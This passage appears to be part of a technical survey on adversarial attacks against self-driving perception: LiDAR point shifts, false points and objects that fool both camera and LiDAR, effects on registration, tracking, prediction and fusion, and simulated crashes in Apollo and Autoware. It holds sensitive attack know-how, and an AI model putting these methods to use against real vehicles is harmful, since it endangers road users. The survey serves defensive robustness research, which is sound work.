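largest change = v Δt tan(θ) / L

Here v is the vehicle's estimated speed, Δt is the time between frames, θ is the maximum steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. With L = 2.5 metres, θ = 1 radian and frames half a second apart, a vehicle that seems to move at 1 metre per second can turn by at most 18 degrees. If two or more changes exceed this limit, the system replaces the suspicious states with ones calculated from the earlier motion.

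The check recognised 44.5 percent of the attacked scenes and lowered the share of crossing paths from 40 to 25 percent. It can't recognise an attack that moves the box without turning it much. Randomly switching off parts of the detector and combining five runs lowered the share to 18 percent, but the extra runs take time that a moving car may not have. Retraining the predictor on attacked states lowered the share only to 35 percent. None of these defences was tested against an attacker who had planned for them.

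An existing consistency check, PercepGuard, flagged only 4 of the 400 attacked scenes. It looks for objects whose boxes move in a way that doesn't fit their class, and in these scenes the car's box still moved like a car's.

### Measuring motion directly from successive scans

Scene flow methods estimate motion without first detecting or tracking objects. They take two successive scans and calculate a motion vector for every point in the first. Their standard metric is endpoint error, the average distance between the estimated and true vectors.

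Velocity estimates are sensitive to small shifts in an object's points because the interval between scans is short. At ten scans per second, moving the points 5 centimetres in the second scan produces a velocity error of 0.5 metres per second, enough to put a three-second forecast off by 1.5 metres. In the usual benchmark, 5 centimetres is also the threshold above which a point counts as moving, so this shift can make a parked car appear to be moving.

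*FlowCraft* (Mahima, Perera and colleagues, 2025) attacked such methods by shifting the points on vehicles and people in the second scan. It left the first scan unchanged because moving a point there also changes the point's true motion. An earlier attack altered the first scan but compared the result with the original motion, which makes its measured error hard to interpret.

FlowCraft searches for shifts that minimise

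−endpoint error + 0.5 × Chamfer distance

The second term penalises visible changes to an object's shape, but there is no fixed limit on how far a point may move. For comparison, the researchers ran PGD with a limit of 0.5 metres. They calculated both attacks on DeFlow, a trained network, and applied the altered scans to five other methods. The table shows the increase in endpoint error for vehicles and people on the Argoverse 2 driving dataset.

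| Method | FlowCraft | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DeFlow (attacked directly) | 246% | 214% |
| FastFlow3D | 51% | 44% |
| ZeroFlow | 52% | 46% |
| ICP Flow + FNN | 305% | 277% |
| NSFP | 72% | 258% |
| FastNSF | 35% | 161% |

When FlowCraft's error term covered only vehicles and people instead of the whole scene, the increase in DeFlow's error grew to 291 percent, so the error was almost four times its clean value.

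NSFP and FastNSF have no trained weights and instead fit a new flow to every pair of scans. Mahima and colleagues conclude that such methods are strongly robust, but their PGD results contradict this. PGD's shifts raised NSFP's error by 258 percent, a larger increase than for DeFlow, the network the shifts were designed to attack. FlowCraft did less damage, probably because NSFP looks for the flow that gives the smallest Chamfer distance between the scans, and FlowCraft limits how much it changes that distance.

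Training also seems to affect vulnerability. FastFlow3D, ZeroFlow and ICP Flow + FNN use the same network design, but ICP Flow + FNN was by far the most vulnerable. Unlike the other two, it was trained on motion labels produced by ICP. The researchers suspect that these labels are too rigid because they are based on the assumption that every cluster of points moves as one solid object.

As in registration and tracking, even an accurate method would show part of the measured damage, because it would follow points that move together. These results also don't show the effect of changes of only a few centimetres, because the PGD limit was 50 centimetres and FlowCraft had no limit.

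### Forecasting occupied space

Networks such as MotionNet detect objects and predict their motion in a single step. Newer occupancy forecasters divide the space around the car into voxels, label each one as free or with a class such as road or car, and predict how the labels will change. There seems to be no published attack on the LiDAR input of either kind of network.

The closest evidence comes from tests of random faults. *OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five occupancy forecasters with simulated bad weather, sensor failures and errors in the occupancy maps. The forecasters received maps at half-second intervals and predicted the next three seconds.

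The newest map affected the forecasts most, as the newest state did for Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. Corrupting only that map lowered the forecasters' mIoU by 17 to 23 percent on nuScenes, so the clean earlier maps did little to correct the error. The same corruption in the earliest map that all the forecasters used lowered mIoU by about 1 percent or less.

Ordinary perception errors did more damage than the added LiDAR faults. The best forecaster, GenieDrive, scored 42.6 with perfect maps. It scored 23.4 with maps that another network estimated from clean camera and LiDAR data, and 21.2 when the LiDAR data contained added faults. An attacker would choose more harmful changes than these random faults, so 21.2 shouldn't be taken as a worst case.

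Zheng and colleagues also gave the forecasters false ego poses, with errors of up to 4.5 metres and 20 degrees in the hardest setting. Averaged over all settings, these errors cut the score of one forecaster, DOME, from 26.8 to 14.1, while the other four lost at most 1.4 points. How much a localization error harms a forecast therefore depends on how the network uses the pose.

### When does the error reach the planner?

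A wrong forecast affects planning only if it changes which paths seem safe. In a preliminary test by Lou and colleagues, randomly placed objects made a parked car appear to drive away from the self-driving car, so the plan didn't need to change. Displacement error measures only how far off a forecast is, so it can be the same for a harmless mistake like this one and a dangerous one.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a case in which the direction did matter. A car was driving beside the self-driving car in the next lane, and the attack shifted its positions by up to 50 centimetres over three seconds. The average sideways error of the forecast rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. The predicted path then crossed the self-driving car's path, and the planning rules of Baidu's Apollo required braking at 12 metres per second squared, harder than most cars can brake on a dry road. The researchers also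 reproduced the attack on the complete Apollo 6.0 software in a simulator.

Planning can fail even when perception looks excellent on paper. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, bypassed the sensors and altered the list of detected vehicles. They looked for errors that

maximise the detection score, provided that the car still crashes

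The search first made one vehicle disappear completely. If this caused a collision, it looked for the shortest disappearance that still caused one. It then restored more and more of the missing detections, added small errors in position and heading, and kept a change only if the score rose and the car still crashed.

The researchers tested two planners in five simulated scenarios. Before the detections reached the planner, they passed through a simple Kalman-filter tracker, which kept a vehicle for one second after it went undetected. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) measured detection quality. It combines mAP with the errors in the boxes and equals 1 for perfect detection. The table shows the errors the search found when it maximised NDS, all of which still caused a crash.

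| Scenario | Detections missed | Mean position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 148 of 475 | 6 cm | 0.81 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 67 of 682 | under 1 cm | 0.94 |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 22 of 728 | 10 cm | 0.96 |
| Turning right | 27 of 627 | 2 cm | 0.97 |
| Turning left | 1 of 390 | 6 cm | 0.98 |

Most of these scores were higher than 99 percent of the scores that BEVFusion, a strong camera and LiDAR detector, achieved on real nuScenes scenes. The average hides the errors because they were concentrated on the vehicle that the car hit, when it was close. In some cases, several position errors in a row gradually pulled the track away from the real vehicle, much as in the tracker hijacking attacks.

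Such failures are easy to miss in ordinary testing. Sadeghi and colleagues had first adjusted the system until it completed 100 runs of each scenario without a collision, despite typical detection errors. But 100 such runs can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

Small random changes to the dangerous combinations of errors usually prevented the crash while the detection score stayed high. This suggests that each combination is unlikely to occur by chance, though there may be many of them. They would also be hard to cause through a LiDAR attack, because the attacker would have to control the detector's errors precisely over many scans. The experiment shows that a high detection score doesn't guarantee safe planning, but it doesn't show that altered scans can produce these errors.

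### Attacks inside end-to-end networks

In an end-to-end network, one stage passes learned numerical features to the next, so an attacker can look for the weakest connection between stages. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) applies this approach to two networks, UniAD and VAD. Both use only cameras, so the results are at best indirect evidence about LiDAR.

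One training method adds harmful noise to the camera images and to the features passed between a driving system's stages. In UniAD, these features pass from tracking and mapping to motion prediction, and from there to occupancy prediction and planning. The method chooses all the noise to raise the sum of the stages' losses, and the network learns to perform well despite it. The method also adjusts the weight of each stage's loss during training so that no stage dominates.

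The table shows the planned path's average error, in metres, over three seconds, before and after this training. The attacks altered only the images. AutoAttack is a standard combination of several attack methods.

| Attack | UniAD, before | UniAD, after | VAD, before | VAD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| PGD, limit on each value | 2.43 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
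| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

UniAD's error under AutoAttack fell by 0.77 metres, but its error on clean images rose by 0.20 metres. With ordinary adversarial training, which alters only the images, the error under AutoAttack was still 2.15 metres or more.

The paper's results show that the training improved VAD by at most 0.11 metres under any attack and worsened it by 0.35 metres on clean images, although the paper reports an improvement of 0.58 metres. The retrained VAD planned better under PGD than without an attack, which suggests that PGD failed to find effective noise.

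In UniAD, the connection from tracking to motion prediction mattered most. Training without noise at this connection led to the largest planning errors under attack, and training with noise at only one connection worked best when it was this one. This fits the simple forecast, in which small errors in tracked positions cause much larger errors a few seconds ahead. However, the noise changed learned features directly, and no one has shown that shifting LiDAR points by a few centimetres could change them in the same way.

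## Are detection and prediction more fragile than registration, and why?

Detection and prediction are probably more fragile than registration when an attacker shifts points by a few centimetres in a street with many walls and other fixed structures. Registration can be more fragile where there are few such structures, or when the attacker adds a moving false wall. Nobody seems to have compared the three tasks directly, so these conclusions are drawn from separate experiments and geometric reasoning.

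### The claim and the missing test

In their survey, Guesmi and Shafique take the common view that detection and prediction are more fragile than registration. They consider detection, segmentation, motion prediction and tracking more vulnerable because small, carefully chosen changes can disrupt neural networks. Registration, pose estimation and mapping may suffer less, they write, because a car can combine them with satellite positioning. They argue this conceptually and don't test it. Satellite positioning may also make the car's whole localization system harder to mislead, while the registration method itself could still be easy to mislead.

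A direct test would run a registration method, a detector and a predictor on the same altered scans. No study seems to have done this. *AD²* (2026), which examines attacks on end-to-end driving systems, notes that most earlier work looked at modules or subtasks in isolation.

Gkillas and colleagues point out that detection and segmentation start from the same LiDAR measurement, so one change could harm both. But their toolkit attacks detectors by shifting 3D points and segmentation networks by altering range images. Zhang, Hou and Yuan came closer to a shared test by running detectors on scans altered to mislead a segmentation network, but they didn't include registration.

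### The separate results side by side

The last column of this table shows whether a fair comparison with the first row is possible.

| Task and system | Change and budget | Score and result | Source | Comparable with row 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, PointPillars | Shifts up to 10 cm | 7 to 11% of mAP kept | Zhang, Hou and Yuan; Gkillas and colleagues | – |
| Detection, SECOND | Shifts up to 10 cm | 42 to 71% of mAP kept | Zhang, Hou and Yuan; Gkillas and colleagues | Yes |
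| Segmentation, Cylinder3D | Shifts up to 8.7 cm | 13% of mIoU kept | Tao and colleagues | Roughly: different score |
| Segmentation, LENet | Range-image values changed by up to 0.3 | 30% of mIoU kept | Gkillas and colleagues | No: budget not in centimetres |
| Tracking, AB3DMOT with SECOND | Shifts up to 20 cm | 68% of sAMOTA kept | Damanaki and colleagues | No: larger budget, different score |
| Registration, ICP | Shifts up to 10 cm | Position error of 14 to 58 cm | Worked examples | No: calculated, not tested |
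| Registration, ICP | Shifts up to 1 m | Mean position error up from 0.07 to 1.86 m | Zhang, Laconte and colleagues | No: ten times the budget |
| Registration, GeoTransformer | Ten regions deleted | 79% of scan pairs registered correctly | *DisorientLiDAR* | No: removal |
| Localization, three SLAM methods | Moving false wall | Error of 3 m or more in 87% of cases | *D-SLAMSpoof* | No: injection |
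| Detection, nine detectors | False parked vehicle of 500 to 1,000 points | Detected in 32 to 54% of cases | Zhang, Panse and colleagues | No: injection |
| Prediction, Trajectron++ | 12 false points near a parked car | Predicted path crossed the planned path in 63% of cases | Lou and colleagues | No: injection |
| Prediction, average of several networks | Recorded positions shifted up to 20 cm | Displacement error up by 86% | Zhang, Hu and colleagues | No: scan unaltered |

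None of the registration results can be compared fairly with the detection results, so the table neither confirms nor refutes the claim. The argument for it has to rely largely on how each task works.

Converting every attack to a common measure of size wouldn't make the comparison fair, because attacks of similar size can do very different amounts of damage. In the KITTI tests by Gkillas and colleagues, shifting points by up to 10 centimetres and removing 0.5 percent of them changed the scans given to the PointPillars detector by almost the same Chamfer distance, about 0.0125. The detector kept 11 percent of its mAP under the shifts and 80 percent under the removal.

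### Why registration should be harder to disturb

Suppose ICP matches 20,000 points between two scans, and 200 of them lie on one parked car. An attacker shifts those 200 points by 10 centimetres in the same direction. The mean shift over the whole scan is

200 × 10 cm / 20,000 = 1 mm

A detector, by contrast, has to find the car from those 200 points, because the other 19,800 provide some context but no measurements of the car itself.

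Registration also has only six unknowns, three for position and three for rotation, and the whole scene helps to determine them. A detector estimates a position, size, heading, class and confidence for every object. An attacker can treat each object separately, because the shifts that hide one car don't have to agree with those that hide another. To change an ICP result much, the attacker usually has to coordinate the shifts on walls, poles and kerbs.

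Learned features add another weakness. In the worked examples, ICP's position error was 1.4 to 5.8 times the largest shift and grew in proportion to it. A neural detector follows no comparable rule, and its confidence can collapse after a small change. Zhang, Hou and Yuan's tests of PointPillars suggest that the cause may be how the network represents the points rather than damage to the car's shape.

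Outlier rejection explains only part of the difference in fragility between registration and detection. ICP's usual filter helps against a false car in the middle of an empty road, because those points have no mapped surface nearby to match, whereas a detector has to classify the same points as a car or not. The filter does little against shifts of a few centimetres.

Prediction can amplify position errors even without a neural network. The three-second forecast from two positions can multiply an error by 13, more than ICP does in either worked example. The forecast from a line fitted to five positions can multiply it by 5, about as much as ICP does in the narrowing corridor.

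Extrapolation can also make a distant false object dangerous. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider it difficult to create a convincing false vehicle within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR. But if a false vehicle further away seems to approach, the predictor may forecast a conflict close to the car. The attacker would have to sustain the false motion over many scans.

However, a complete driving system may make prediction less fragile than it is in most experiments on research networks. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, Baidu's Apollo smooths trajectories before prediction and may make no prediction for objects that move too slowly. Earlier attacks targeted a neural predictor that Apollo uses only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that the attack by Lou and colleagues would fail against Apollo because the system wouldn't predict the motion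 of a parked car.

### Do the scores exaggerate the contrast?

Average precision can make a small difference look large because it counts each box as either right or wrong. Pose error has no such cut-off and grows gradually, so the same change can look large in one score and small in the other.

If an attacker moves an entire scan 10 centimetres forward, an accurate detector moves a car's box by the same amount, and the box still overlaps the true one enough to count as correct on KITTI. ICP places the self-driving car 10 centimetres too far back on the map. The full shift counts as registration error but doesn't lower the detection score, although both results match the shifted points. When the software combines the two results, the errors cancel, and the detected car appears in the right place on the map.

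ICP would look much more fragile at large attack budgets if each result were scored as right or wrong. *DisorientLiDAR* uses a position limit of 0.3 metres. When Zhang, Laconte and colleagues attacked ICP with a budget of 1 metre, the mean error was more than three standard deviations above that limit. Nearly every scan would therefore fail, and ICP's score would collapse as completely as that of PointPillars.

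At 10 centimetres, ICP would probably do much better. Its extrapolated mean error is just under 20 centimetres, so most scans would pass, although scans from the most vulnerable places would fail. KITTI's limit for cars is similar, about 28 centimetres of sideways error. With comparable limits, PointPillars loses about nine tenths of its score, while ICP would probably lose much less. The ICP estimate is untested, but it suggests that scoring doesn't explain the whole difference.

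On nuScenes, CenterPoint lost about two thirds of its AP for cars under shifts. The benchmark's distance limits are generous, so this drop suggests that many cars were effectively missing from the output rather than slightly out of place.

### When averaging doesn't protect registration

Averaging works well against random errors. *Unlocking Generalization Power in LiDAR Point Cloud Registration* (2025) tested a learned method on KITTI scans after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres along each axis. The share of scan pairs it registered correctly fell only from 94.5 to 92.0 percent on average. The share did not change for pairs recorded about 10 or 20 metres apart, but it fell by 3.3 percent at 30 metres and 6.5 percent at 40, where the two scans overlap less.

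Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari found that detectors also cope with random shifts of about this size, so random noise gives little reason to call either task more fragile. The difference appears when an attacker chooses the shifts. Coordinated shifts of the whole scan don't average out, because moving every point 10 centimetres in the same direction moves the mean by the same amount.

Surroundings with little structure weaken the averaging argument further. The 1-millimetre figure for the parked car assumes that every point helps equally to fix the position in the direction of the shift. Put the same car in the corridor whose walls lean 10 degrees, with its rear facing along the corridor. The other 19,800 points lie on the walls, which hardly constrain the lengthwise position. From the point-to-plane equation, the error is

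200 × 10 cm / (19,800 × sin² 10° + 200) ≈ 2.5 cm

That is 25 times the simple average, because the car contributes 1 percent of the points but a quarter of the lengthwise constraint. Between two perpendicular walls, the same shift would move the result by about 2 millimetres.

Averaging protects a registration result only while the real points remain in the average. If they stop matching, even a small share of false points can determine the result, as five sliding points did in one rural scene simulated by Tanaka and colleagues.

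Learned registration loses some of this protection when it relies on a few matches, as the networks in *DisorientLiDAR* do. In this respect, they resemble a detector that depends on a small part of the scan, and the usual contrast between geometric methods and neural networks doesn't apply.

The robustness of registration also depends on the reference cloud. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of LiDAR Odometry and Localization*, Yang, Pham and Yang (2024) simulated 18 kinds of bad weather, noise and changes in point density. The position error of odometry rose from 0.5 percent to more than 80 percent, while localization on a stored map remained accurate. One likely reason is that localization corrects each new pose against a clean map, whereas odometry accumulates errors. The simulated faults were random, so these results don't show how large an error a deliberate attack could cause.

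If an attacker moves every scan forward by the same 10 centimetres while the car drives straight ahead, consecutive scans still align correctly. Odometry then measures the right motion, but localization on the map is 10 centimetres off. Whether registration is robust to an attack can therefore depend on whether the new scan is compared with the previous scan or with a map.

Yang and colleagues also restored odometry almost to its accuracy on clean scans by recognising noisy scans and smoothing them. This defence would probably help less against coordinated shifts, because if all the points on a wall move together, the wall stays smooth and the filter has nothing obvious to remove.

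### One wrong pose affects every object

A detection error usually affects one object, while an error in the ego pose displaces all objects on the map. If the pose error stays constant, their speeds remain correct but they may appear in the wrong lanes. If it changes between scans, they also seem to move.

For example, a false heading change of 1 degree in half a second makes a stationary car 50 metres away appear to move sideways at about 1.7 metres per second. A registration error that looks small in degrees can therefore cause wrong predictions for many road users at once.

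Zhang, Luo and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure on recorded nuScenes data. They added an error of less than 1 metre to the ego pose, then ran the detector BEVFusion, the tracker AB3DMOT and the predictor Trajectron++. In the single example they show, the predictor wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the self-driving car. They also changed the pose directly, so the result does not establish that such failures are common.

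A car with a wrong ego pose may still be able to brake for an obstacle, even if its estimated position is in the wrong lane, because the detector measures objects relative to the car. A missed detection can prevent that braking. Counting only the affected objects would therefore exaggerate the danger of a registration error.

### Where the ordering holds and where it reverses

For shifts of up to 10 centimetres, the case that detection and prediction are more fragile than registration is strongest when ICP compares a scan with a stored map in well-structured surroundings. Between two perpendicular walls, the calculated position error stays below about 14 centimetres, roughly half the 29 centimetres that would take a car to its lane line on a local road. Shifts of the same size make PointPillars miss most objects. In the narrowing corridor, however, ICP's error can reach twice the 29-centimetre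 limit while SECOND may still find many of the cars, so a robust detector could keep working after registration fails.

Similarly, deleting the points in the sector around a vehicle usually hides it from a detector, while registration can often use the remaining points. Zhang, Laconte and colleagues cite simulations by Endo, Javanmardi and Kamijo in which localization errors grew as more of the scene was hidden and could become significant once half or more was hidden. But if most of the useful landmarks lie in one direction, the location of the gap matters more than its size. In simulations of such places by Nagata and colleagues, a gap of less than a quarter of the view caused large errors.

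The clearest exceptions come from injecting false points. A false car away from mapped surfaces can fool a detector and leave registration almost unchanged, while a false wall close to a real one can shift the pose by metres without hiding any road user. In *SLACK*, Kumar, Vattikonda and colleagues (2025) trained a network to add false points to scans. The attack needed only a fraction of the points in a scan to severely degrade SLAM navigation and maps.

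The most harmful kind of change may differ between the tasks. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that shifting existing points harmed a detector more than adding points did. Gkillas and colleagues found the same for PointPillars. The largest localization failures, by contrast, came from attacks that added points. A test that used only small shifts would therefore make registration look more robust relative to detection, and one that used only false walls would do the opposite.

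Segmentation is among the tasks most vulnerable to coordinate shifts, at least for Cylinder3D. Each label depends on the shape of a small area, so the network can't average an error over the whole scene as ICP can. Deleting points does less harm than shifting them. The range-image networks can't be ranked reliably because their perturbation budgets don't convert to centimetres.

Tracking several objects seems less fragile than detection when the errors vary from scan to scan. AB3DMOT kept a much larger share of its score than its detector did, though more lenient scoring may partly explain this. Coordinated errors are more dangerous because they can give a track a false velocity.

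A wrong class label can also break a track. In a recorded scene, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a nearby vehicle's label from car to motorcycle for half a second. AB3DMOT tracks each class separately, so it dropped the car's track and started a new one for a motorcycle. The new track was too short for Trajectron++ to make a forecast, so the prediction stage left out a real vehicle. Because the researchers changed the label directly, the example doesn't show how easy it would be to cause the same failure by altering LiDAR points.

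## Do other sensors limit the damage?

A camera or a second LiDAR can limit the damage from altered scans if the software can act on the data that are still correct, but some systems can't. In simulated drives with Autoware, an attack erased a parked car from the LiDAR data while the camera could still see it, and the self-driving car hit it in all five runs.

### Early, intermediate and late fusion

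Driving software can combine camera and LiDAR data at three stages. Early fusion joins the measurements before a network has analysed them, for example by projecting each LiDAR point into the camera image and attaching its depth to the pixel it lands on. In intermediate fusion, separate networks turn the image and the point cloud into numerical features, and another network combines these, often on a shared bird's-eye-view map. According to *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023), most current fusion detectors work this way.

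Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and merges the two lists of objects. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, give a typical rule. A LiDAR box and a camera box belong to the same object if

overlap(LiDAR box projected into the image, camera box) > τ

where τ is a threshold. Late fusion is easier to debug than the other two, and engineers can replace one detector without retraining the other.

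The usual security argument for fusion assumes that an attacker can't deceive all the sensors at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that, as long as one sensor is unaffected, some fusion method could use it to correct the result. But the car may not use such a method, and the software also has to work out which sensor's data to rely on.

Two simple late-fusion rules show the difficulty. Suppose a LiDAR attack works 90 percent of the time, whether it hides a real car or creates a false one. The camera is not under attack, but it misses 10 percent of real cars and reports a false car in 2 percent of the places where the attacker might want one. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the results are:

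| Rule | Real car hidden | False car accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 1 − 0.1 × 0.98 = 90% |
| Both sensors must agree | 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91% | 0.9 × 0.02 = 2% |

Each rule protects well against one attack but barely against the other. A trained network can weight the evidence more finely, but it has the same trade-off.

### Evidence that fusion helps

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the most direct comparison, using four versions of the image detector YOLOv4. One used only camera images, and another used only LiDAR data converted to a depth image. The third combined both at the input (early fusion). The fourth combined their features near the output, which the paper calls "late" fusion but this report defines as intermediate fusion. On clean Waymo data, the camera version scored 32.2 mAP, the LiDAR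 version 23.8, early fusion 36.1 and intermediate fusion 35.0.

PGD then altered either the pixels or the LiDAR points, but not both. The fused detectors generally stayed more accurate than the detector that used only the attacked sensor. Early fusion did much better than intermediate fusion when the attack could change the whole image, but the two were nearly equal in the other tests.

However, these detectors only had to draw flat boxes in the image. That requires no distance measurement, so the camera could supply almost everything when the LiDAR data were wrong, but a planner needs to know how far away the object is. Wang and colleagues also tested AVOD, an existing camera-LiDAR detector that uses an overhead view of the points, and shifted points harmed it much more. They suggest that an overhead map preserves every shift, whereas projecting the points into a depth image and filling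 the gaps smooths out some of the shifts.

Adversarial training worked poorly on the fused detectors. Training on attacked images lowered the early-fusion detector's score on clean data from 36.1 to 20.0 and made the detector more vulnerable to shifted LiDAR points. Training on attacks against both sensors at once avoided some of these problems but made the detectors only slightly more robust.

*Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested seven 3D detectors on nuScenes. Five used only cameras (FCOS3D, BEVDet, BEVDepth, DETR3D and BEVFormer), and two combined cameras with LiDAR (TransFusion and BEVFusion). In one test, the attack placed a small pattern on every object in the image. The table shows mAP for four of the detectors.

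| Detector | Sensors | No attack | Pattern covers 5% of the object's box | Pattern covers 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Cameras | 34.7 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 37.0 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| TransFusion | Cameras and LiDAR | 67.2 | 55.6 | 46.5 |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and LiDAR | 68.5 | 39.1 | 29.1 |

The fused detectors also lost much less accuracy when every pixel was changed slightly. A single gradient step that changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 lowered BEVFusion's nuScenes detection score by 10.0 points and BEVFormer's by 30.6.

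These results show that LiDAR protects a detector against altered images. The study included no LiDAR-only detector for comparison, so it doesn't establish whether cameras protect a detector against altered scans.

The *ATLAS* benchmark of Zhang, Panse and colleagues comes closer, since it altered only the LiDAR data. Its one camera-LiDAR detector, LoGoNet, detected the larger parked false vehicles in 37 percent of cases, although the camera images showed no vehicle there. The rate was 32 to 37 percent for the four LiDAR-only detectors that also used a single scan. LoGoNet lost every targeted vehicle when the simulation deleted all the points in a 20-degree sector. When the simulation left some points in a 60-degree sector, LoGoNet lost 68 percent of the targeted vehicles, compared with 71 to 77 percent for the other four.

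LoGoNet did somewhat better against larger false vehicles that kept a constant distance from the car, accepting 12 percent of them while the other four accepted 10 to 28 percent. It differs from them in more than its cameras, so we can't tell from these figures how much the cameras contributed. But the figures give little reason to expect that adding a camera will by itself stop an attack on the LiDAR.

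### When a network leans on one sensor

A fused network learns in training how much to rely on each sensor, and it can learn to rely heavily on one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that BEVFusion was more vulnerable than TransFusion when they altered only the images, but less vulnerable when they altered only the LiDAR points. When they altered both, BEVFusion tended to do worse. TransFusion first lists possible objects from the LiDAR points alone, while BEVFusion uses both sensors from the start, so false image features affect BEVFusion's results earlier.

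Cheng and colleagues attacked six camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera alone, leaving the LiDAR data correct. The detectors included DeepInteraction and BEVFusion-PKU, one of two detectors called BEVFusion. In an initial test with a pattern on the road surface, DeepInteraction still found all the objects, but BEVFusion-PKU missed those near the pattern.

To find out where each network was vulnerable, they searched for image changes p and a mask M, which sets how strongly the changes apply at each place, that minimise

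detection scores² + λ × mask values²

with both terms averaged. The first term rewards changes that make objects disappear, and the second keeps the mask close to zero wherever the changes have little effect. The strong areas that remain show where the network is sensitive. If the mask was on average more than three times as strong on objects as on the background, Cheng and colleagues called the network object-sensitive. Otherwise they called it globally sensitive.

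Patterns on a target object worked against all six fused detectors and a camera-only one, lowering the target's average confidence from 0.728 to 0.156. On the two globally sensitive networks, a pattern in the background hid nearby objects, and mAP fell from 82.4 to 35.3. The score without an attack, 82.4, is well above the 67 to 69 that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues measured for fused detectors on the full nuScenes validation set, so the test scenes were probably easier than average.

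In these tests, the network received correct LiDAR points for the objects it missed, but the false image features outweighed them. Fusion can therefore fail even when one sensor is correct, and false LiDAR data could outweigh correct camera data in the same way.

### False points that agree with the camera

A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. In the simplest camera model, a point x metres to the side, y metres up and z metres ahead appears at the image position

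(f x / z, f y / z)

where f is the focal length. Doubling x, y and z leaves this position unchanged, so every point along the same line of sight lands on the same pixel. The camera's box around a car therefore corresponds to a region of space that widens with distance, called a frustum. False LiDAR points anywhere in the frustum agree with the box.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, whose two tracking cases used this idea, first tested false points placed without regard to the camera. Some fused detectors accepted fewer than 1 percent of them. When the false points lay inside the frustum of a real vehicle, all eight systems in the study were significantly vulnerable:

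- PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR use only LiDAR.
- Frustum-PointNet and Frustum-ConvNet first find an object in the image and then examine the LiDAR points behind it.
- AVOD and EPNet combine learned features.
- Baidu's Apollo runs separate detectors and merges their results.

A random cluster of false points worked about as well as one shaped like a real vehicle. The attack could create a false object, hide a real one or make it appear at a different distance, and it got past existing defences against false LiDAR points.

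The camera image can help reveal a false LiDAR distance. A car 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres away looks as tall in the image as a 75-centimetre object 15 metres away. Software that compares an object's apparent size with its LiDAR distance could detect the error, especially if it has already identified the object as a car. Two cameras mounted apart can also estimate distance directly. Both checks become less precise as the distance grows.

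The attack also needs a real object in the right direction. On an empty road, the camera image contains nothing to confirm the false points, so fusion still offers good protection.

### One object that misleads both sensors

Cao and colleagues showed that a single physical object can fool both the camera and the LiDAR, contrary to the basic assumption behind combining them. An object's shape determines both where the LiDAR points lie and how the object looks in the image, so changing the shape alters both. They started with a digital model of an ordinary object and searched for small changes to its surface that would make both detectors miss it. The search combined simulated images and point clouds in one calculation so that both always showed the same shape.

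The tests covered four combinations of detectors. The LiDAR detector came from Baidu's Apollo 2.5 or 5.5, and the camera detector was either Apollo's or YOLOv3. An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object, so a successful attack would have defeated even a rule that accepts a detection from either sensor alone.

In 100 KITTI scenes per object, an altered traffic cone and an altered bench went undetected every time, and an altered toy car went undetected in 91 to 97 percent of scenes. The alterations moved the surfaces by about 3.4 centimetres on average. With changes half as large, the cone still went undetected in 93 percent of scenes. Random changes of the original size worked in only 8 percent, so the attack depended on searching for effective changes.

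The altered cone also caused a crash in each of 100 simulated runs with Apollo, while a normal cone caused none. All the runs used the same single-lane road, so they give little evidence of how the crash rate would vary between streets. In a test with real sensors on a scale model of a road, both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions.

The objects were no larger than a child's toy car, and finding them required full knowledge of the detectors. An object designed for one combination of detectors worked against another about 75 percent of the time. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) generates altered 3D objects using only the confidence values that the detectors return, and these objects transfer between camera-only and camera-LiDAR systems.

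An attacker can also combine two separate attacks. Khan and colleagues, working only in simulation, added coordinated false signals to the camera and the LiDAR at the same time, and the fused system reported false objects with high confidence. Keeping two kinds of interference aligned on a moving car would be much harder in practice than placing one object.

### Correct camera, erased points and a crash

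Detection scores don't show whether a car would have avoided a collision. *Poster*, a short conference paper by Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2025), tested the complete Autoware software in a simulator. The attack erased the LiDAR points of a parked car in the vehicle's path, at rates that earlier experiments had measured on moving vehicles. The table shows how often the vehicle hit the parked car.

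| Set-up | Collisions |
|---|---|
| LiDAR only, CenterPoint | 5 of 5 |
| LiDAR and camera, CenterPoint | 5 of 5 |
| LiDAR and camera, PointPainting | 5 of 5 |

Five runs under identical conditions can't establish an exact rate. If the true collision rate were 55 percent, five collisions in a row would still occur about once in 20 attempts. The explanation for the crashes is more convincing than the count, because it follows from the way Autoware combines its sensors:

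1. Autoware groups nearby LiDAR points into clusters.
2. It projects each cluster into the camera image.
3. It measures the overlap with the boxes that the camera detector has found.
4. It labels the cluster as an object if the overlap is large enough.

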